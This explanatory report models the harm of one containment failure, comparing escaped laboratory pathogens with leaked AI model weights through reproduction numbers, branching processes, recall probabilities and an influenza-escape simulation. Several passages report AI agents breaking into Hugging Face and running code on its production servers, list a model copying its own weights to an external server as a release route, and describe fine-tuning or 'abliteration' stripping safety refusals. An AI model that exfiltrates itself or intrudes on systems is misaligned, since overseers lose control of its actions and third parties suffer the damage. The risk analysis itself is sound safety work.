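# Modelling the harm of one containment failure in escaped pathogens and leaked AI model weights

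## What is being compared, and what a risk estimate needs

A containment failure happens when something dangerous leaves the control of the people responsible for holding it. Microbiologists have dealt with pathogens escaping from laboratories for more than a century. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a newer version of the problem, because anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy, run and change it. Below, "release" means the moment of escape in either field. Two invented cases illustrate it.

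A technician in a high-security laboratory inhales a few particles of an influenza strain that does not circulate among people. She feels well and goes home. Over the next week she may infect nobody, only her husband, or her husband and several passengers on a bus, and anyone she infects may or may not infect others. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) simulated this situation in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, tracking laboratory workers and their contacts through the first days of an epidemic.

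An intruder with a stolen password copies a 1.5-terabyte file from an AI company to a server in another country. The company keeps the original, and its service runs as before. The copy does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable machines. Whoever holds it may keep it secret for years or post it publicly the same evening.

### Weights, and what a copy needs to run

The file in the second case contains the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare, defines weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Training a model means adjusting these numbers, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet, while others release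 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Model weight files have grown since *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) put most of them at under 256 gigabytes, small enough for people to share easily and without trace. Moonshot AI's data sheet for *Kimi K3*, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Hyperstack, which rents out computing power, downloaded the model and measured 1,560.94 gigabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, expected the large size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice or prevent. That may be true inside a well-monitored data centre, but outside one, Kimi K3 fits on a single portable disk and can be transferred in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

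Running the copy takes hardware, software and some skill. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the release notes of a free program for serving models, the easiest set-up is eight NVIDIA B300 processors or eight AMD MI355X processors, and one command starts the model. Hyperstack ran it on 32 older NVIDIA H100 processors, which rent for $64 an hour in total, or roughly $46,000 for a month of continuous use. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack sells such rentals and has an interest in making this look easy, but its account gives the date and measured timings of an actual run.

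Part of that ease came from the developer publishing the model openly, which let programmers have the serving software ready on the day of release. A thief with the weights of a closed model would have more to work out. Besides computing power, RAND names only one other prerequisite, the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because more employees need to know it, an engineer can carry it out in memory, and an attacker might infer it from the weights themselves. The thief avoids the cost of training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less.

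Fine-tuning changes what an existing model does by training it further, at a small fraction of the original cost. Bengio and colleagues mention using it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. It can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Users can also remove such safety constraints by "abliteration". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site. This count of search results doesn't measure how often the models are used for harm.

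A developer that keeps its weights private can update safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer's access or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available, because users can then copy, modify, rehost and redistribute the model where the developer cannot see it.

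### Reproduction numbers

Epidemiologists describe transmission with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. R0, pronounced "R naught", is its value when nobody is immune and nobody has yet responded to the outbreak. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, name three main factors, which are how long a person stays contagious, how often that person has contact with others, and how likely each contact is to pass the infection on. If infected people are contagious for five days, meet ten people a day and infect 4 per cent of them, R is 2.

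If R is below 1, each generation of cases is on average smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If R is above 1, the outbreak can grow. The review *Infectious Disease Modeling* describes this only as the potential for an epidemic, and a chain of infections that starts with one person may still end by chance. Quarantine and vaccination work by lowering R, but vaccination cannot lower R0 because R0 is defined for a population without immunity.

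R0 depends partly on how people live, because this affects contact rates. For measles, the literature usually gives a range of 12 to 18, based on data from 1912 to 1979, but a 2017 review that Delamater and colleagues cite found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3. R0 does not measure speed or severity. Two infections with an R0 of 2 may differ in whether the next case appears within days or months, and in whether the disease is fatal.

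### The factors of an estimate

A risk estimate has to supply both of those missing pieces, the severity and the time. It can do so with four factors: *p*, the probability of a release in a given period; *s*, the probability that the release spreads; *h*, the harm per year if it does; and *T*, the number of years the harm lasts. Their product is a severity-weighted risk, that is, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm expected if it happens:

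risk = *p* × *s* × *h* × *T*

Duration is a separate term in the formula because a long, mild harm can equal a short, severe one. A release that kills 100 people a year for six months and one that kills 5 people a year for ten years both kill 50. The formula simplifies by treating yearly harm as constant. Where harm rises or fades, *h* × *T* stands for the total over time. This total must be an average over only the releases that spread. If the agents that spread most readily are also the deadliest, an average over all agents is too low.

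Published estimates rarely separate the factors. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes two ranges from an assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. One is an annual probability of 0.002 to 0.1 per cent that an accident in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens causes a global pandemic. The other is a toll of 4 to 80 million deaths from a laboratory outbreak of wild-type influenza. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year, but this is only an illustration because the ranges do not cover the same set of viruses. As is typical, the probability combines *p* with *s*, and the death toll combines *h* with *T*. Combining *h* with *T* loses little information for a pandemic that burns out, but for leaked files that nobody can recall, it hides *T*, the factor on which the comparison most depends.

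The rest of this report assumes that the release has happened, so *p* is set to 1. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. Their model starts with one infected laboratory worker, without modelling how the worker became infected, and follows the next 100 days. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 192 combinations of test frequency, test sensitivity and delay before isolation.

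This choice is practical because the probability of release depends on air filters, staff training, passwords and network design, which have little to do with what happens afterwards. The historical record is also a poor basis for estimating that probability. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths, but it omits unreported leaks, and small leaks are easy to miss. The record for weights is shorter still. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, while RAND had counted at least one leading model, arguably two, as irreversibly leaked by 2024. These findings are compatible because a leak by someone with legitimate access need not involve a theft.

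### Kinds of pathogen release

The harm from an escape depends heavily on how the agent behaves once it is outside. Anthrax sickens people who inhale its spores but does not ordinarily spread from person to person. In April 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk ran for several hours without one of its exhaust filters. Dhawan and colleagues cite Soviet reports of 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true toll remains unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records. Most patients lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant. The outbreak ended after about six weeks, when no more of the people who had inhaled spores fell ill.

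The formula omits harm like the deaths at Sverdlovsk, where the infection did not spread from person to person. It therefore needs another term, *d*, for the harm a release does even if it goes no further. The expected harm after a release has happened is then *d* + *s* × *h* × *T*.

Other agents do pass between people, and an escape may or may not be contained. Public-health measures contained the SARS infections that began in laboratories in 2003 and 2004, but the H1N1 influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 spread around the world and stayed in circulation. Dhawan and colleagues attribute its reappearance to a laboratory accident.

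A release is self-limiting if chance, the public-health response or a lack of susceptible people stops the spread without anyone having to find every source. Anthrax at Sverdlovsk and the laboratory SARS infections fully fit this definition. The 1977 influenza fits only partly, because the virus kept infecting people after the first wave passed. The claim that pathogen releases end and weight leaks do not is therefore a hypothesis to test, and the 1977 influenza, a well-known laboratory release, is evidence against the part about pathogens.

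### Kinds of weight release

The important difference between weight leaks is who ends up with a copy. A lone thief, such as an intelligence service or a rival company, may tell nobody, because its advantage lasts only while others lack the model. There may then be very few copies, and recall, the removal of every working copy, is at least conceivable if the developer learns of the theft. Nearly all the harm in this case falls under *d* and depends on what one holder decides to do.

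It is harder to keep model weights within a closed group, such as a criminal network whose members trade the file or researchers given conditional access by the developer. Meta gave researchers this kind of access to its LLaMA model, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* reports that the weights were circulating publicly within a week.

Once the file is public, other people keep unchanged copies, called mirrors, and make altered versions, called derivatives, such as fine-tuned models. Hosting sites can take the original down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A file that was stolen in secret can become public at any time, and nobody can reverse that.

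*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) sorts weight releases by route instead: an outsider or insider steals the weights, the model copies itself to an external server, or the company publishes them. The route matters most for *p*, while the other factors depend more on how many holders there are and what they aim to do.

Most of the available evidence concerns weights that were posted publicly, usually deliberately by their developers. This evidence is a reasonable guide to how copies spread. It is less useful for estimating the harm from stolen frontier weights, because closed models are on average more capable than open ones and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a stolen model might circulate without any of the mitigations that can accompany a planned release.

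### Where the comparison is weak

Each new infection with an escaped pathogen may cause illness or death, so the number of infections is a rough measure of the harm. The number of copies of a leaked weights file may be a poor measure, because copying the file does not itself injure anyone. A million people might download a model and use it to write letters, while one capable group with a single copy might do serious damage.

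Unlike an escaped virus, copies of model weights also have good uses. CBS News reports that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, the company used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified the work as an attack.

The two cases also have different baselines. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) defines such a pathogen as potentially highly contagious, potentially highly deadly and not currently present in the human population. Almost all the harm from its escape is therefore marginal harm, meaning it would not have happened without the release. A leaked model enters a world that already contains other models, and its marginal harm shrinks as freely available ones catch up. The parity date, when an equally capable model is free to download, may therefore end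 *T* even though every stolen copy still works.

A model usually does harm through a person who uses it, but not always. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, and DW reported that they ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents executed their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. This was not a release of weights, and OpenAI could still pause some of its work on its models afterwards, but it would have no such control over copies on other people's machines.

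## The mathematics of spread for infections and for copies

The standard tool for calculating *s*, the probability that a release spreads, is the branching process. In this model, each individual produces a random number of successors, independently of the others. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (Miller, 2018) works through the theory for infectious disease and notes that it also applies to invasive species and to mutations building up in cancer cells. A branching process can represent anything that multiplies and disappears at random, including copies of a file, although the results for files are rather different.

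### How often one infection dies out

Suppose one infected person enters a large population in which nobody is immune. Let *q* be the probability that the chain of infections starting with this person ends by chance while it is still small. The chain ends if the person infects nobody. It also ends if the person infects one other and that person's chain ends, which has probability *q*, or if the person infects two others and both of their chains end, which has probability *q*², and so on. Writing P(0), P(1) and P(2) for the probabilities of infecting nobody, one person and two people gives

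*q* = P(0) + P(1) × *q* + P(2) × *q*² + …

The assumptions behind this equation are that the chains do not interfere with one another and that later cases spread the infection in the same way as the first. Both are reasonable while an outbreak is small.

The simplest choice for the probabilities is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when there are many independent opportunities and each is unlikely to produce one. If infected people infect R others on average, the sum reduces to

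*q* = exp(−R(1 − *q*))

One solution is always *q* = 1. If R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, and Miller calculates the probability one generation at a time to show that the smaller one is correct. At R = 2, the first person infects nobody with probability exp(−2), or 13.5 per cent. Putting 0.135 into the right-hand side gives 17.7 per cent, the probability that the chain ends within two generations. Repeating the step gives 19.3 and then 19.9 per cent, and the values settle at 20.3 per cent. About two thirds of the chains that die out therefore end with the first person.

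At R = 1.1, just above the threshold, the equation predicts that 82 per cent of introductions die out. Simulations with realistic households and workplaces give similar results. When Merler and colleagues simulated laboratory escapes without any response, the probability of an outbreak rose from about 25 per cent at R0 = 1.1 to over 80 per cent above R0 = 2. The Poisson equation gives 18 per cent at R0 = 1.1 and 80 per cent at R0 = 2.

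An outbreak is much less likely to die out by chance if several people carry the infection out. *Respondent-driven sampling and an unusual epidemic* (2014) gives the probability that all the chains die out as *q* raised to the power of the number of people infected at the start. At R = 2, this probability falls from 20 per cent with one infected worker to under 1 per cent with three.

The same paper also covers outbreaks in which the first case infects a different number of people on average than later cases do, which matters for laboratories because they can monitor their own staff. Suppose early isolation reduces the average number of people the worker infects to 0.5, while everyone infected later still infects two others on average. The probability that the chain dies out is then exp(−0.5 × 0.797), or 67 per cent. Isolating one person early more than triples the probability that the escape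 ends by chance, even though it doesn't slow the infection once it reaches the community.

### Uneven spreading

The Poisson distribution applies when all infected people are about equally likely to infect others. For many diseases, that likelihood varies considerably from person to person, which an average such as R0 does not show. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) drew attention to this variation after the SARS epidemic, in which certain people infected unusually large numbers of others.

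Epidemiologists measure how unevenly an infection spreads with the dispersion parameter, *k*. They assume that infectiousness varies between people according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can have a long tail, and that each person infects others at random at their own rate. A lower *k* means more uneven spread. According to *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a small *k* roughly equals the share of infected people who cause 80 per cent of new infections. The paper lists estimates of about 0.1 for the original virus behind COVID-19, 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS, a related coronavirus disease.

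With this kind of variation the equation for dying out becomes

*q* = (1 + R(1 − *q*)/*k*)^(−*k*)

For SARS, R = 3 is at the top of the range that Merler and colleagues cite. With *k* = 0.16, the equation gives *q* = 76 per cent, whereas the Poisson equation gives 6 per cent for the same R. *q* is higher with *k* = 0.16 because 62 per cent of infected people infect nobody, compared with 5 per cent under the Poisson distribution.

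The table shows the effect at R = 2 for four distributions with the same average. In the second, which Miller uses as an example, every infected person infects either three others or none.

| How infections vary between people (average of 2) | Infect nobody | Chain dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14% | 20% |
| Three or none | 33% | 37% |
| Gamma variation, *k* = 1 | 33% | 50% |
| Gamma variation, *k* = 0.16 | 66% | 84% |

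Uneven spreading makes an epidemic less likely, but the outbreaks that survive start faster. With the SARS values, the second generation averages three cases across all introductions, and about eight across only those in which the first person infects somebody. Public-health staff would therefore tend to see either nothing or a sudden cluster.

The estimate of 76 per cent depends heavily on *k*, which is difficult to measure. Investigators reconstruct who infected whom as a transmission tree. The people at the ends of its branches appear to have infected nobody, but some may have infected people the investigators never found. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* re-estimated *k* without these people, and the median for SARS rose to 0.87. With *k* = 0.87 and R = 3, the probability of dying out falls to 36 per cent. Excluding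 them all probably overcorrects, because many really did infect nobody, so 36 and 76 per cent are better read as the ends of a range.

### What a response changes

If R is below 1, every chain ends. The first case leads on average to R cases in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. The average total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.6 the average outbreak has 2.5 cases, including the first. Under the Poisson distribution, 55 per cent of outbreaks consist of a single case and 3.5 per cent reach ten or more.

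In *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) estimated monkeypox's R between people at 0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42), using surveillance data from 1980 to 1984 from what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. That implies an average chain of 1.4 cases. They call such outbreaks stuttering chains. New chains kept starting because people caught the virus from animals, but each was bound to end because R was below 1.

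Measles can spread in this way where most people are vaccinated. In December 2014, about 40 people caught measles at Disneyland in California, and 91 further cases followed in the state. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* estimates R at 0.69. The formula gives the same number, since 131 cases from 40 starting points average 3.3 per chain. The confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 1.04, so even the data from an outbreak of this size are not enough to establish that R was below 1.

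A public-health response usually begins when several people are already infected. If it then brings R down to 0.6, each current case leads to R/(1 − R) = 1.5 further cases on average. The total is proportional to the number of people infected when the response starts, so delay raises it. The strength of the response matters most when R is just below 1. Reducing R from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the further cases per infected person from 19 to 9.

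*Transmission patterns of smallpox* reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, which give an idea of how often responses succeeded. The median initial R was 2, with a range of 0 to 38. About a third of the outbreaks ended with the first generation of cases. The median outbreak had 4 cases and the largest had 134. These countries had vaccinated many people and had experience with the disease, so an unfamiliar pathogen might be much harder to stop.

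The guarantee that chains end when R is below 1 also requires reasonably steady conditions. *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R0 below one* (2021) shows that the expected size of an outbreak can grow if transmission fluctuates for everyone at once. Suppose R is 1.6 in cold weather and 0.3 in mild weather, and the weather is equally likely to stay cold or mild for four generations. The average R is 0.95. But one case leads to 6.6 cases in the fourth generation in cold weather and almost none in mild weather, an average of 3.3. Most outbreaks still shrink, but a minority grow enough to raise the average.

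### Why an uncontrolled epidemic still peaks

An uncontrolled epidemic eventually slows because fewer people remain susceptible. In a model where everyone mixes evenly, is equally susceptible at the start and gains lasting immunity on recovery, an infected person infects on average two thirds as many others as at the start when two thirds of the population is still susceptible. With R0 = 1.5, that average is exactly one, and the number of infected people peaks. The share of the population that must be immune to reach this point, 1 − 1/R0, is the herd-immunity threshold.

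New infections continue past the peak because many people are still infectious when the epidemic reaches it. The final share of the population that catches the disease, *z*, depends on the risk each person faces over the whole epidemic. *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* derives it by adding up the risk of infection at every moment, which gives a total of R0 × *z*. A person escapes infection with probability exp(−R0 × *z*), and the share who escape is 1 − *z*, so

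*z* = 1 − exp(−R0 × *z*)

For R0 = 1.5 the solution is *z* = 0.58, so the epidemic infects 58 per cent of the population, although immunity in 33 per cent would have been enough to make infections decline. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023) proves that this excess cannot exceed about 29.8 per cent of the population. It is largest at an R0 of roughly 2.15 and shrinks above that, because a more infectious disease leaves fewer people to infect after the peak.

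When the epidemic ends, nobody is infected. With 42 per cent of people still susceptible, a newly infected visitor would on average infect 0.63 others and start a chain of fewer than three cases. A pathogen can therefore be self-limiting even if every attempt to control it fails, but only after it has infected most of the population.

Replacing *q* with 1 − *z* turns the Poisson equation for dying out into this one, so at R0 = 2 both the probability of an epidemic and the share infected are 80 per cent. The two numbers differ when spreading is uneven. Miller finds that the probability of an epidemic depends on how infections vary between people, while the share infected depends only on R0. Superspreaders change how many people each case infects, but in a well-mixed population they do not change the total risk that a susceptible person faces. An escaped virus with *k* = 0.16 and R0 = 2 would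 cause an epidemic only 16 per cent of the time, but that epidemic would still infect 80 per cent of people.

The result fails if immunity fades or the virus changes enough to infect people again. People then become susceptible again, and the infection may settle at a steady level instead of vanishing. The H1N1 influenza that returned in 1977 did something similar and stayed in circulation.

### What epidemic models of malware borrow

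Computer scientists began applying these equations to malicious software long before anyone worried about leaked weights. The closest match is the worm, a program that copies itself between machines over a network. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* models a worm that picks its targets at random and derives the same equation as the simplest epidemic model, in which infected hosts never recover. Early growth is exponential, so the time needed to reach most machines increases only with the logarithm of their number. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles every hour infects about a thousand machines in ten hours and a million in twenty.

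That paper also models patching, which is the counterpart of vaccination because a patched machine is no longer vulnerable. It compares distributing the patch from a fixed number of servers with a peer-to-peer system, in which each patched machine passes the patch on. Fixed servers can supply only so many machines per hour, which puts them at a disadvantage against an infection that grows exponentially, whereas a peer-to-peer patch can spread exponentially too.

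Malware can spread from machine to machine or from a central source, such as a website that infects its visitors. *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (2019) distinguishes the two and fits epidemic models to real data. Its models suggest that malware signatures, the patterns antivirus programs use to recognise a threat, work best against central sources. Pathogens can also spread in both ways. Influenza passes between people, and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk came from one exhaust pipe.

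This distinction applies well to leaked weights. While the file is on a single website, the rate of new copying depends on the number of interested visitors, not on how many copies already exist. A reproduction number has little meaning at this stage, and closing the site stops further copying. Once downloaders repost the file or share it directly with each other, each copy can lead to more copies, and the equations for infections begin to fit.

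*Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* argues that the standard epidemic picture fails for computer viruses because they spread on networks in which a few machines have vastly more connections than the rest. An average such as R does not show this variation. Popular file-hosting sites play a similar role in the spread of model weights, so removing a file from them should slow new copying far more than removing it from the same number of randomly chosen servers, though it would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

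The models borrow exponential early growth and the protection of vulnerable machines from epidemiology, and both hold up well. The analogy is weaker where a person has to act, because a weights file moves only when somebody chooses to download it, whereas a worm runs by itself on a machine whose owner never wanted it. *Respondent-driven sampling and an unusual epidemic* covers surveys in which participants recruit their acquaintances. These surveys are arguably a better parallel for file sharing than worms are, because each step requires a willing person. The researchers who fitted the malware data left the limits of their analogy to future work.

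### A model of copying and removal

The following simple model of a leaked file uses invented rates and is meant only for comparison with infections. Each public copy leads to new copies at a rate *b* per day, and hosting companies delete each copy they control at a rate *m* per day. If the companies can reach every copy, this is a birth–death process, for which *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (2012) gives the standard result. The copies are certain to disappear eventually if *b* is no greater than *m*. Otherwise, they survive indefinitely with probability 1 − *m*/*b*. The ratio *b*/*m* corresponds to R for infections.

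Now suppose that a share *u* of new copies ends up where no host can delete them, for example on private disks or on servers in a country that ignores takedown requests. Starting from one copy within reach, let *q* be the probability that every copy eventually disappears. The next thing to happen to the copy is either deletion, with probability *m*/(*b* + *m*), or copying, with probability *b*/(*b* + *m*). After copying, full removal requires the new copy to be within reach and both copies' descendants to disappear. This gives

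(*b* + *m*) × *q* = *m* + *b*(1 − *u*) × *q*²

With *u* = 5 per cent, the probability of full removal is 96 per cent if copying runs at half the speed of deletion, and 86 per cent if it runs at nine tenths. With *u* = 0, it would be 100 per cent in both cases. Bringing R below 1 guarantees that a chain of infections ends, but for files it only makes full removal more likely, because a single copy out of reach prevents it. Such a copy can last indefinitely, whereas infected people recover or die whether or not anyone finds them.

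Fast deletion still helps a great deal at the start. It loses most of its value for recall once many copies exist. If *n* copies are each out of reach with probability *u*, independently of one another, the probability that all of them are within reach is

(1 − *u*)^*n*

If each copy has a *u* = 5 per cent chance of being out of reach, the chance that all of them are within reach is 60 per cent with ten copies and 0.6 per cent with a hundred. Under independence, a recall's chance of success can be no higher than this, since hosts might also refuse to delete a copy or act only after somebody has copied it again. The result depends almost entirely on *u* × *n*, the expected number of copies out of reach, so a thousand copies with *u* = 0.5 per cent give nearly the same answer as a hundred with 5 per cent.

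### Testing the independence assumption

Copies on the same service or under the same legal system are not independent. If each copy has a 95 per cent chance of being within reach, the probability of recalling all of a hundred independent copies is 0.6 per cent. If the copies instead sit in ten independent groups of ten, and each group is either wholly within reach or wholly out of it, the probability rises to 60 per cent. If all hundred belong to a single group, it is 95 per cent.

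Uncertainty about *u* has a similar effect. Suppose *u* is equally likely to be zero, because every holder cooperates, or 10 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but the probability of recalling all hundred copies is now just over 50 per cent, so 0.6 per cent is not a general upper limit. The formula underestimates the chance of recall when copies tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

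Other kinds of dependence make recall harder. A takedown notice may prompt people to save a copy they would not otherwise have kept, and those who expect a takedown have a reason to store it out of reach. The attempt at recall would then raise both *u* and *n*. The groups also become more varied as a file spreads, so ten thousand copies scattered over many countries are much less likely than ten copies to all sit on cooperative services. Finding out which effect is stronger requires records of real takedowns.

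The developer also has to know that the recall is complete. A hosting company can count downloads but not the copies that downloaders later made on their own disks, so a recall could succeed without anyone being able to confirm it.

Copies out of reach do not strictly last for ever, since disks fail and people delete files they no longer use. If five hidden copies remain, each with a 20 per cent yearly rate of loss, and nobody copies them again, the last one would survive for about 11 years on average. Anyone who makes a fresh copy in that time extends the expected survival time.

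With *n* = 1, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of recall, which would be badly misleading for a theft. The 5 per cent was a share of public copies, most of them on ordinary hosting services. A thief who hides the only copy deliberately puts it out of reach, so *u* may be close to 1. Recall then depends on whether investigators can identify the thief and seize the disk before a second copy exists, and raising the number to an *n*th power does not help to estimate that chance.

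The thief also decides how long *n* stays at 1. A file the size of Kimi K3 takes three and a half hours to transfer. If every holder passes it to one new person in that time, the number of copies doubles each round and reaches 128 after seven rounds, or about a day.

### What plays the part of immunity

Copying a file to one computer does not protect other computers from receiving it, and the owner of a copy can download it again. Demand can still run out, because only so many people want a given model and have somewhere to store 1.5 terabytes. The number of new downloads per day would then rise, peak and fall, and its graph could look just like an epidemic curve. But a fall in downloads is poor evidence that a leak is ending, because everyone who wanted a copy still has one after downloads stop, whereas the number of infected people falls to zero after new infections stop.

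Leaked weights have counterparts to immunity, but these reduce the harm without affecting the copies. Programmers can patch software flaws that criminals find with a leaked model. Banks and email providers can improve their defences against automated fraud. Better models can also make the leaked one obsolete by the parity date.

A patch protects against one flaw, and only on machines where somebody installs it. Fine-tuning or better surrounding software could also give an old model abilities that nobody had found when it leaked, so its potential for harm could rise before it falls.

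Deleting one copy from a public site achieves little until very few mirrors remain, because a user who finds one mirror gone can download the file from another. Epidemiologists know a similar effect well. Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, calculate how many infections one newly infected person prevents by isolating during an established epidemic. At R = 1.01 that person prevents about 100. At R = 3 their formula gives only 0.2, because nearly everyone whom that person would have infected, directly or through others, catches the disease from somebody else. They call this overdetermination.

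### Harm as a rate added up over time

To compare the two kinds of release, harm needs a common form. Let *h*(*t*) be the harm per year at time *t* after the release. The total is the area under that curve, or in mathematical notation

H = ∫ *h*(*t*) d*t*

This integral takes the place of *h* × *T*.

For a pathogen, *h*(*t*) is roughly the number of new infections per year multiplied by the average harm per infection. If the harm per infection stays the same, total harm depends only on the number of infections. In a town of a million people, an uncontrolled epidemic with R0 = 1.5 infects about 583,000. If one infection in a thousand is fatal, about 583 people die, whether the epidemic lasts three months or a year.

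Roberts and colleagues measure harm by the number of infections for this reason, but they list conditions under which this measure fails. Harm also depends on the timing of the epidemic if patients fill the hospitals so that others go without treatment, or if treatments improve so that later infections do less damage than earlier ones. The number of infections also doesn't measure severity. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* notes that the rates at which patients need hospital or intensive care do not appear in its final-size equation. These rates affect how much suffering an epidemic causes, but not how many people it infects.

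For leaked weights, *h*(*t*) is the number of harmful uses per year multiplied by the extra harm that each use causes. More copies increase the harm only to the extent that they reach more people who would misuse the model. Suppose that a million people download a model and ten of them use it for fraud, each causing $100,000 of additional losses a year, or $1 million in total. A single stolen copy used by one organised group could cause $5 million a year. Judged by the number of copies, the first leak would look a million times worse, although it causes a fifth of the harm.

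How long the harm lasts can also differ greatly from how long the copies last. If a leak initially causes additional harm at a rate of $10 million a year, and that rate halves every year as defences and rival models improve, the total harm is limited to $14.4 million even if the copies last for ever.

The result changes if part of the yearly harm never goes away. Suppose that $500,000 persists each year because some victims never install patches and some users prefer the leaked model to newer ones, while the remaining $9.5 million halves annually as before. The declining part adds up to $13.7 million. The persistent part starts at one-nineteenth the size, but its cumulative total exceeds that amount after about 27 years and continues to grow.

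## Simulations of a laboratory escape

The equations for spread take R as given and leave out how far people commute, how many cases doctors notice and how many days pass before anyone acts. Epidemiologists can include these details by simulating a population person by person. They repeat each simulation many times because chance strongly affects the first weeks of an outbreak.

### An influenza escape in Rotterdam

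Merler and colleagues built a simulation of this kind for the Netherlands. They used census data to create an artificial population and assign its members to households, schools and workplaces. In the model, households account for 30 per cent of transmission, workplaces for 19 per cent and schools for 18 per cent. The remaining 33 per cent comes from random encounters, which are more likely between people who live close together. Members of the team had previously checked the model against data from the 2009 influenza pandemic.

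Each run started with one infected worker at a laboratory with 50 to 150 staff. Nobody can know the R0 of a modified influenza virus in advance, so the researchers tried values from 1.1 to 2.5. They counted an escape as contained if the disease disappeared within five months and infected fewer than 1,000 people, and as an outbreak otherwise.

The simulated response begins three days after the first detected case. The authorities close the laboratory, quarantine its workers' households and shut 90 per cent of schools within 30 kilometres for 21 days. They also trace the contacts of every known case and quarantine the households of infected contacts. Tracers find 60 per cent of the people a case infects at home, school or work, but only 30 per cent of those infected in random encounters.

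The full response keeps the probability of an outbreak below 10 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent or more without a response, but only if R0 is about 1.5 or lower. Estimates of R0 for the 2009 pandemic virus range from 1.2 to 1.6, so the response would probably contain a similar virus that escaped. It could easily fail against a virus like the 1918 influenza, with an R0 of 1.8 or higher.

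Contained outbreaks had a median of three infections. In the hardest outbreaks to contain at R0 = 1.5, tracers had to find 58 infected people and isolate about 500 people in total.

A response that fails to contain the virus still slows it. At R0 = 1.5, epidemics that continue despite the response last more than a year and peak at 10,000 to 15,000 new cases a day. Undetected escapes cause epidemics that end within a year but peak at 200,000 to 300,000 cases a day and infect 49.5 per cent of the population on average. The failed response reduces the peak to about a twentieth of its undetected level. This estimate is probably optimistic, because tracers would have to keep finding the same share of contacts with more than 10,000 new cases a day, and the response parameters include no limit on staff.

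### Detection, delay and location

An escape goes undetected if the virus spreads through random encounters while nobody identifies a case among the laboratory's workers and their households. When R0 is above 1.5, up to 5 per cent of simulated escapes go undetected if each early case has a 60 per cent chance of being detected, and up to 15 per cent do if that chance is 40 per cent.

A simplified example shows why the difference is so large. Suppose that the worker infects two people at home and nobody else connected with the laboratory. If each of the three independently has a 60 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of missing all three is 0.4³, or 6 per cent. If each has a 40 per cent chance, it is 0.6³, or 22 per cent. Influenza is especially easy to miss because many infected people have no symptoms, and those who do may assume they have seasonal flu.

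At R0 values below 1.5, most of the remaining outbreaks come from these undetected escapes, which faster quarantine cannot help to contain. When the authorities recognise an escape in time, they contain it in nearly every run.

The higher the R0, the sooner the authorities have to act to contain the virus. At R0 = 1.2, containment is very likely even if they take 30 days to act, provided they detect more than 60 per cent of infected close contacts. At R0 = 1.5, they can take up to 10 days but need to detect more than 80 per cent. For more transmissible viruses, they have to start within three to five days. If tracers found infections from random encounters about as often as those at home or work, the authorities could contain viruses with an R0 of up to 1.6 or 1.7.

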